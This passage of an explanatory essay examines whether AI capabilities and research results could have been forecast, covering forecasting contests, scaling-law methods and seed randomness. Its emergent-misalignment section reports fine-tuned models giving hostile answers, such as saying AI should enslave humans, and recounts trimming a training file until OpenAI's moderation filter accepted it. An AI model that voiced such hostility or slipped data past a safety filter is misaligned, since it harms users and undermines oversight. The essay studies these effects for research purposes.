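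Organisers must also decide which results count. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH in 2023 also reported a score about ten points higher, but the contest excluded the higher score because the method used data that the rules didn't allow. Soon afterwards another paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, and readers argued over whether that was like taking a calculator into an exam. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that people were forecasting. The AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' persuasiveness, but OpenAI abolished the category in April, so the question was never resolved.

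For broader questions, a person may have to act as the judge. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Those forecasts are about Bostrom's judgement as well as about AI. LEAP used a related method in one question, asking forecasters to predict what the panel would later conclude. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised how the institute had presented the answers, because someone who expects 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report.

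The greatest limitation of these contests is that they cover only questions somebody thought to ask. Forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest predicted how high MATH scores would go, but no question covered whether models would do better if they wrote out their reasoning, as Minerva did. Organisers need a measure that already exists and will still exist at the deadline, so they tend to choose abilities that people have already noticed. The results therefore can't show whether forecasters would have predicted a new kind of behaviour that had no benchmark or name.

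## Blind tests of whether a research result was surprising

Researchers who discover a behaviour that no contest covered can still find out whether their colleagues would have predicted it. They describe the experiment to people who don't know the outcome and ask which result they expect, listing the real one among invented ones so as not to give it away. Hindsight can't distort the answers, and respondents can't miss the real result just because they didn't think of it, since it is one of the options. The survey has to be done before publication, because the experts best placed to answer will soon hear the result afterwards.

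### The survey on emergent misalignment

In February 2025 a team supervised by the AI researcher Owain Evans announced a phenomenon it called *emergent misalignment*. The team had *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learned to write insecure code, as the team expected, but also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a bored user look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

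The team also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly requested it, for example to teach a computer security class. Neither kind of training had a similar effect. The effect apparently came from the malice implied by secretly giving flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this a "little survey" and says the respondents did not expect the result. The 2026 article and its supplement don't give the number of respondents, the rating scale or the average ratings, so a reader can't tell whether the respondents found the real results slightly or far less likely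 than the invented ones.

Evans, who was in a position to know, says that the team already had the result when it ran the survey but didn't tell the respondents. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) calls the survey "pre-registered", though, which could suggest that it came before the experiments.

The order didn't affect the respondents, who didn't know the real results either way, but it does affect how far we can trust the list. People who know the real results may unintentionally invent alternatives that are too ordinary, which makes the real ones stand out. Writing the list before the experiments would have prevented this. The team also surveyed this result because it was strange, so the survey can't show how often experiments surprise experts in general.

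A rating of "very surprising" isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives each of 40 strange results a 5% chance of being real should expect about two of them to be real.

### Claims that the result was to be expected

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the article in a peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The first referee found the leap from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". The second referee first called it an unexpected effect, but wrote in a later report that it "isn't surprising", because a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If training on insecure code disturbs that direction, the model might stop refusing all kinds of harmful requests.

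Both referees knew the result when they wrote, so hindsight may have influenced either of them. But we can still check the second referee's argument, which implies a different result from the one the team found. A model that can no longer refuse should help anyone who asks for something dangerous. Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests, while giving hostile answers to innocent ones. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become hostile in the same broad way. The 2024 study might still have led someone to ask whether other general traits depend on a single direction, which would have been a good reason to run the experiment but not a prediction of its result. Researchers have since found a direction for emergent misalignment.

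Some people who worry about AI say that they had expected something like this for years, because nobody understands how models generalise from their training. Their forecast was correct, but it would have been just as correct if the model had become obsessed with its own reward signal or adopted an obscure moral principle. Someone could make that forecast and still think any particular case very unlikely, such as praise for Nazis after training on insecure code, just as someone could expect *some* new ability to appear in a larger model and still think each particular ability very unlikely. The success of the general forecast therefore doesn't show that anyone foresaw this case, and the survey is no evidence against the general forecast, because it asked about particular results.

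The hostility also took an unusual form. According to the first referee, writing on misaligned AI had focused on systems that harm people as a means to another end, such as their own survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers instead expressed pleasure in human suffering.

Evans offers an explanation that could have led someone in 2024 to predict hostility in particular. A language model learns about many kinds of character from its training text. Few of these characters secretly sabotage code but are kind and honest in everything else. Generally malicious characters are much more common, so a model trained to sabotage code may shift towards one of those. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no such argument from before the discovery. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also states that, to the team's knowledge, no one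 had predicted this type of behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues later found that the broadly malicious solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is less easily disturbed. This helps explain the result, but they found it by comparing models they had already fine-tuned.

Some new cases are hard to predict even for people who know about the phenomenon. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer all requests, including harmful ones, to measure their dangerous abilities. These models were somewhat malicious themselves, which Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed. Someone who relied on the team's experiment with models trained to comply with harmful requests would probably have expected Anthropic's models to be harmless.

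### Whether anyone could have asked

Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley made the discovery partly by luck, while their team was studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned in training. OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file for an experiment with insecure code, so Betley removed the most suspicious-looking examples until the file passed. He then asked the resulting model how aligned it was with human values, though he later couldn't say why, and it gave much lower ratings than the original model. Sztyber-Betley suggested testing whether it was actually misaligned. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it eventually produced a clearly hostile answer.

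Other people could easily have asked whether training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse in other ways. The first referee mentioned other recent papers on how one kind of misbehaviour generalises to others. The team adapted its coding tasks from a 2024 paper, and OpenAI already offered fine-tuning as a service. The hostile answers were therefore surprising largely because people hadn't asked the question.

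Finding the right answer was harder. When the team used 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect was very weak, so a smaller trial might have found nothing. Even with the full training data, the model gave a misaligned answer to the final wording of the question about humans and AI only about 5% of the time. Asking it ten times would have given only a 40% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, showed almost no effect. Researchers later produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on other data, such as bad medical advice. A small experiment could therefore have revealed the phenomenon if somebody had chosen suitable data.

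The survey didn't test whether researchers would have thought of the question, because it supplied the question.

### Experts and a trained model

Emergent misalignment is a single, unusually strange result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can predict the results of ordinary experiments. Participants saw pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and had to say which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time.

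Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs to 25 experts in language processing, five on each of five topics. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so some were probably just lucky.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one method newer than that. The system was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), only seven more than the experts, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time. On the full test set it was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence because luck can't explain it. It was also right for 21 of 33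 pairs in which the new ideas had never been published, though coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which may be better than chance, although Wen and colleagues regard it as no better than guessing. They asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, a model that picked at random each time would have scored only 25%.

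The fine-tuned system might have been using a shortcut, such as picking the newer method, since both methods in a pair come from the same paper and researchers usually publish when their own new method wins. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older method won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it more likely to pick them. They then used a language model to suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. On pairs where such a shortcut would have pointed to the wrong answer, the system's accuracy averaged 68.5%, lower than usual but still well above half. They acknowledge that it may rely on misleading features they didn't test.

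If the 77% is genuine, most of these outcomes were predictable in principle. The system beat the base rate using information from before the experiments, and for the unpublished ideas it did so without the roughly 100 hours of work each took to carry out. But the experts, many of whom had published on the same topics, did no better than chance. Their failure shows how well experts can predict in nine minutes without special practice, so we can't infer from it that no method would have worked. The same applies to the researchers who were surprised by emergent misalignment.

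### How much error no forecaster can remove

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated a limit on how accurate a forecast could be, which beating the experts does not establish. In their benchmark of research judgement, *TasteVal*, a model or a human expert proposes a series of machine learning experiments, and an AI agent runs them. In a separate test of forecasting, several models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, using a description of each experiment and the earlier results in its series.

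They divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the series. If scores had been changing by an average of four points, a prediction that was two points off would have a scaled error of 0.5. They capped scaled errors at 2 so that a few wild predictions could not dominate the average. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

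To estimate how much of the error was unavoidable, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The scores varied, so even a forecaster who knew the true average for every experiment would have had an average error of 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this minimum. The true minimum is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out small differences in how the agent carries out the same description, so the models have probably closed more than half the gap.

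A better forecaster could eliminate the remaining error above the floor, but no one could eliminate the error below it using only the description and the earlier scores. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but the curve they fitted assumes that errors will eventually fall to the floor, so it is not evidence that they will. On this task they compared the models with simple rules, so the results don't show how well human experts would have done.

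### Models that predict their own generalisation

In 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. They chose 100 subjects on which people seek advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned copies of a model, each on slightly malicious advice about one subject. They recorded how each copy answered questions about other subjects. They then showed the original model some of the bad advice and trained it to give the same answers as the copy fine-tuned on that advice. If this works for new subjects, a developer can estimate how a set of training data will change a model without first training one on it.

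A model with 4 billion parameters predicted how malicious the answers would be on subjects it hadn't practised with, and did so better than the simpler methods the researchers compared it with. The method didn't work for a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers were cautious in their claims, because anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that malicious career advice will lead to malicious financial advice. They wanted to test the method on effects that would surprise a person, but couldn't reproduce any in the models they used, which had at most 14 billion parameters.

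Someone could also ask GPT-4.1 to rate the survey's list. Its training data ends in June 2024, eight months before the team announced emergent misalignment, so the ratings wouldn't draw on reports of the result. If GPT-4.1 rated the hostile answers as much more likely than the invented results, that would suggest that the respondents could have foreseen the hostile answers. Otherwise, we would know only that GPT-4.1, like the respondents, had failed to predict them.

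## Predicting large models from smaller ones

A forecaster can try to avoid relying on judgement by measuring small models and calculating how a larger one will perform. In 2022 this looked hopeless for tasks like three-digit addition, on which small models scored close to zero. Researchers have since argued over whether those models were really failing to improve, and have developed several ways to measure progress that ordinary scores don't show.

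### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. On an exact-match test, it earns a point only if every token of its answer is right.

Suppose every answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five imaginary models, from smallest to largest.

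| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Expected number correct out of 200 | Chance of scoring zero on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 21 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 70 | almost none |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount from each model to the next, and nothing sudden happens inside any of them. But a researcher using a 200-question exact-match test would usually see a score of zero for the smallest model, close to zero for the second, and about 35% for the largest.

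The short test is part of the problem. With 20,000 questions, the smallest model would get about 20 right, which would give a forecaster a first point on the curve. But a longer test wouldn't straighten the curve, because the tenth power would still make it low at first and steep later.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by extrapolating the accuracy per token and raising the result to the tenth power. Equivalently, if L is the model's loss per token on the correct answers, the exact-match score is e^(−10L), so a fall in L from 0.69 to 0.11 produces the whole rise in the table. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the true accuracy per token is 0.90, a prediction of 0.88 gives an exact-match score of 28% instead of 35%.

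Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly right answers, and the improvement with model size became gradual. They found that more than 92% of the jumps in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a rule for multiple-choice questions. They also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They knew where GPT-3's jumps were when they chose the more lenient scores, so they explained the jumps but didn't forecast them.

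Critics have replied that the harsh score may be the one people care about, since a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless and a program that nearly works may not run. They have also replied that some jumps persist under gentler scores. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. This measure can rise by arbitrarily small amounts, yet it stayed flat in weaker models and then began to climb.

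Both of those tests are multiple-choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explained why scores on such tests are especially hard to predict. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, and spreads the other 97% over words that aren't options. The scorer compares only the options, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 4%, twice as much as the small model did, but gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option 5%.

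Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed computing power in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%, and marking each question right or wrong lowered it further. Giving partial credit for probabilities did little to help. Averaging over a benchmark smooths out some of the noise in single questions, so these correlations don't show how far off a forecast of the overall score would be.

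### Backtests and forecasts

Most of the evidence for forecasting methods comes from *backtests*. A researcher takes existing test scores, fits a formula only to those of the small models, and checks how well it predicts those of the large ones. In a forecast, the researcher commits to a prediction before anyone knows the result. Backtests are popular because a researcher can quickly run one on dozens of tasks without waiting for a company to train its next model.

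A backtest can make a method look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, the researcher may choose the formula, the tasks or the cutoff between small and large models after seeing which choices work. Even an honest researcher does this by trying two formulas and recommending the one that better predicted the known results. Second, the method may need inputs that didn't exist before the outcome, such as models that other companies trained later.

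### Methods from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI made the best-known real forecast. Before it finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, the average is over problems, C is computing power, and α and k are constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

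OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for one group of 23 problems, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

OpenAI says it made these predictions using only information from before the training run, which would rule out fitting the formula to GPT-4's results. But it recorded them privately, so outsiders can't check the date or the wording. It also kept only problems that every model in the analysis solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore shows that a weak ability can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in computing power, but it didn't test whether anyone could predict an ability that the small models showed no sign of.

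The same report gives an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and says whether taking it was a good decision. For instance, a man who accepts a 90% chance of losing $50 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision, even if he wins. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, apparently because they judged the bets by how they turned out. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although extending the trend would have predicted a further decline.

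In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's success. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded a fixed number of times. If a model needs 50,000 attempts to succeed ten times, its pass rate is about 0.02%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They measured a series of small models this way, fitted a curve, and predicted the coding score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. They reported an error of 0.05%.

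They report that this was also a real forecast, although the same team made the prediction and trained the model. The method only works on tasks where a computer can check thousands of answers, and on a multiple-choice test it would mostly measure lucky guesses. Shengding Hu's team also found tasks on which performance accelerated faster than the usual formula allows. Finer measurement reveals the early part of such a curve, but the forecaster still has to know the shape of the rest.

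Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. They then predicted the score on a new task with an S-shaped curve,

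score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers and the other letters are constants.

In their backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Even when the smaller models scored only slightly above chance, the curve often predicted where scores would rise steeply, and it did much better than a curve based on computing power alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of that level, because by 2024 many of the smaller models had near-perfect scores on tasks that had once seemed to require huge ones.

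They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves remained accurate, and this time nobody could have adjusted them to fit. But placing a new model on the curve requires its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. The registered prediction was "a model with these benchmark scores will get this score on word unscrambling". To predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform, a forecaster must first estimate its three numbers from the planned computing power, which adds another source of error.

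Snell and colleagues addressed the hardest case, in which every available model scores at chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. Their procedure works backwards from this pattern. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples. For each number of examples D, they estimated E, the loss at which scores begin to rise. They fitted the formula

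E = k · (log D)^α + c

and extended it down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, will start to do the task.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To find the method's range, they discarded the stronger versions of the small model one by one until the predictions failed.

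| Task | How much more computing power the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A prediction counted as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is a generous margin for a large model, since Snell and colleagues estimate that Meta's LLaMA 2 would need about 325 billion parameters, up from 70 billion, to lower its loss by 0.15. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

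This was a backtest, and they compared rival formulas on the same four tasks. A version without the logarithm predicted less well. They made one forecast whose outcome was unknown, that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve programming problems in the APPS benchmark at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion parameters and solved 0.16% of the problems. They could not check the forecast because that would take a larger model trained on the same data.

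Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the method's fourfold lead would give a leading company at most about a year's warning.

### Tests on more tasks and later models

Inventors of forecasting methods report results for the tasks they tried. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on a wider range of tasks. They found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of them, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

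The same three researchers then helped to test whether the formulas were at fault. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of 144 public training runs. The network predicts a new model's later scores on 66 tasks from its scores in the first fifth of training and the probabilities that model gives to individual words in a sample of text. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true future loss. The fixed formulas did about four times worse on unfamiliar families of models than on familiar ones, while the network stayed more accurate.

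Hu and colleagues conclude that the limits of existing formulas are "not fundamental to the prediction problem". Their result shows that a task can look erratic to someone with the wrong formula and still be predictable. But the network needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so a company would have to spend a fifth of the money before getting a forecast. The errors are also small partly because the scores varied little. On ten standard benchmarks, guessing each task's past average gave errors of about 2 to 9 points.

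Another approach is to measure how well a model follows a correct solution that it couldn't have written. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions written by experts (in practice, stronger AI models) and computed 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much computing power. The typical error on ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from the loss and 5.5 for predictions from computing power.

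This was also a backtest, but as a safeguard, Patel and colleagues chose among the 80 measures by how well each predicted the later part of the early data, without looking at the final scores. They haven't shown that the same curves hold from a small model to a large one, or on hard reasoning tasks. They did compare models of different sizes for choosing between 25 collections of training text, which is easier because it doesn't require predicting how high each model will score. By applying their best measure to tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power, they could pick the better of two collections for a 1-billion-parameter model more than 85% of the time.

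A forecast from size or computing power can also go wrong because training methods improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of models released since 2022. For each amount of computing power, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, then checked whether this limit held for models released in the following months. It held on four of six benchmarks, meaning that the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. An error of two points can still mean that 4% of models beat the limit, twice the expected 2%.

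The limit failed mainly on hard mathematics problems, where newer models kept exceeding it. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the limit on these problems rose from 3% among the earliest models in their data to 94% among the latest, so a forecast based only on model size would have been badly wrong. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since they held the number of parameters fixed here but not the computing power. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the limit rose from 15% to 52%. The main test also covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used, so it measures how well forecasts last over time and provides little evidence about larger models.

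Small models sometimes give poor predictions because researchers haven't trained them well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one graphics chip. At each size, they tried different combinations of training settings, such as how strongly each step adjusts the parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't see a reliable trend. With 256, they found an accurate one, which they tested on models of up to 268 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so researchers who found no pattern in them may have searched too little.

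Careful tuning extends the range of reliable prediction only so far. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate batches of 128 runs at each size, and the curves agreed near the data but spread apart when extended much further. They disagreed most about the constant in the formula, the loss that no amount of scale removes, because small models' losses are too far above it to reveal it. These fits also predict loss rather than abilities. Models trained on the same text tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, but a forecaster who can predict a future model's loss still may not know its abilities.

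### Which methods someone could have used in 2020

A single method that predicts GPT-3's arithmetic is enough to refute the claim that this ability was unpredictable in principle, even if the method was invented years later. The method must use only evidence available at the time and less compute than the full training run. It must also work on cases its inventor didn't use to design it, because otherwise writing down the right answer would count as a method.

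Several of the later methods could not have helped in 2020. Ruan and colleagues needed dozens of public models, and the network trained by Hu and colleagues needed a library of public training runs, neither of which existed yet. But OpenAI had smaller GPT-3 models, which it could have sampled as often as it liked and fine-tuned on any number of computer-generated sums. If the fourfold range that Snell and colleagues found on their best tasks also applied to arithmetic, a developer could have predicted GPT-3's jump at about 2 × 10²² operations from models trained with about 5 × 10²¹. They didn't test arithmetic, so this is a plausible guess, but someone with the original models could check it.

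Even a successful check would not show that a researcher in 2020 should have known. The researcher would have had to invent the method and then choose it over others that seemed just as reasonable. Snell and colleagues learned that their formula needed a logarithm by comparing its predictions with the right answers, which the researcher wouldn't have had in 2020.

Choosing among the several methods is still difficult. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the prediction from expert solutions was off by 0.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, while the prediction from computing power was off by 10.5. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the prediction from computing power was almost exactly right and the one from expert solutions was off by 6.9 points. All the curves had fitted the early HellaSwag data well, so a forecaster could not have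 used the fit to pick the one that turned out to be right.

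## Repeated training runs and the part played by chance

Researchers who predict large models from small ones usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. But a random seed determines each model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. If two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities, a researcher with one model of each size can't tell whether the larger one succeeded because of its size or because of luck.

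### How luck can look like a threshold

Suppose every model either learns a task and scores 80%, or fails to learn it and scores 0%. The probability of learning it rises steadily over five sizes of model. The last three columns show what three researchers might find if each trained one model of each size. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Size | Probability of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C |
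|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A would report that the ability emerges at size 3, and B would report size 5. C would see it appear, disappear and return. The average score rises by 16 points at every step, yet about 57% of such series contain a single clean jump like A's or B's.

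A real threshold, with every model failing below size 3 and every model succeeding from there on, would also produce A's results. If a real threshold were equally likely to fall at any of the four steps, A's exact results would occur 25% of the time. The gradual version produces them about 20% of the time, so A has almost no evidence for a threshold. Training ten models of size 3 would distinguish the two possibilities much better. All ten would give the same result if there were a real threshold, but in the gradual version that happens only about once in 500 attempts.

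The published curves for GPT-3 and LaMDA show one model at each size. LaMDA's arithmetic jumped at a larger scale than GPT-3's, which may be due to differences in data and design or to chance.

### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by training small networks from hundreds of seeds. They trained 250 networks at each size to count from one number to another, using examples of length 30 or less, and tested them on examples of length 60. For addition, they trained 200 networks at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. To succeed, a network had to learn a procedure that also worked on longer problems than those it was trained on.

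At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. Zhao and colleagues then drew a separate curve for each seed number, as if a researcher had used only that seed. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly, while the one for seed 205 was nearly straight. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so neither number is special, and each curve is a series of independent draws, like those of the three imaginary researchers.

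On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average over all seeds rose more smoothly. The share of networks scoring above 20% also grew gradually, as did the average score of those networks, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

That exception shows that luck doesn't explain everything. The smallest networks all failed at the longer additions, and the runs then split abruptly into two groups at three layers, or at a width of two *attention heads* (the parts of a network that select which earlier words or digits to use). In counting, networks with a single layer failed at the longer sequences however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a minimum capacity for the task. The threshold is real, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably place it too high.

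Chance can make larger models look worse. As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, the average score fell over some range of widths and then recovered. It fell because fewer networks succeeded at those widths, although the scores of the successful networks kept rising.

A strict scoring rule can also make scores look more divided than they are, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the addition analysis with a continuous measure. For each problem, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged over problems. The networks still formed two groups on this measure.

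### Chance in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

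When MMLU made up 5% of the training mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%. The smaller model's copies also split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU answers. In a statistical test, the chance of so clear a split was less than 1 in 1,000 if the true distribution had a single peak.

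MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. The lower group mostly failed to answer in the required format, and many copies in the upper group had learned little more than to pick an option. The experiment therefore shows that luck can determine whether a model learns a format, which is a much smaller change than acquiring knowledge or a dangerous skill. The copies also started with identical weights in all their other layers, so they weren't independent training runs.

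In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Every training example fitted two rules, the correct one for English (move the main auxiliary verb) and a simpler one (move the first auxiliary verb). For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the first rule gives a grammatical question. Three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Testing on sentences like those in training couldn't have identified these models, since both rules give the right answers there.

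Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of public models with ten complete training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all ten succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Models of the same size also learned it at different points in training, though larger models learned earlier on average. These results are for a single prompt, and when Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings, only seven of the ten largest models completed them all.

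They also found part of the cause. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model, 1,000 steps apart. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one reproduced most of the improvement. In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani compares each head to a lottery ticket that might learn the necessary pattern. A larger model has more heads and so more tickets, which would explain why scale makes success more likely.

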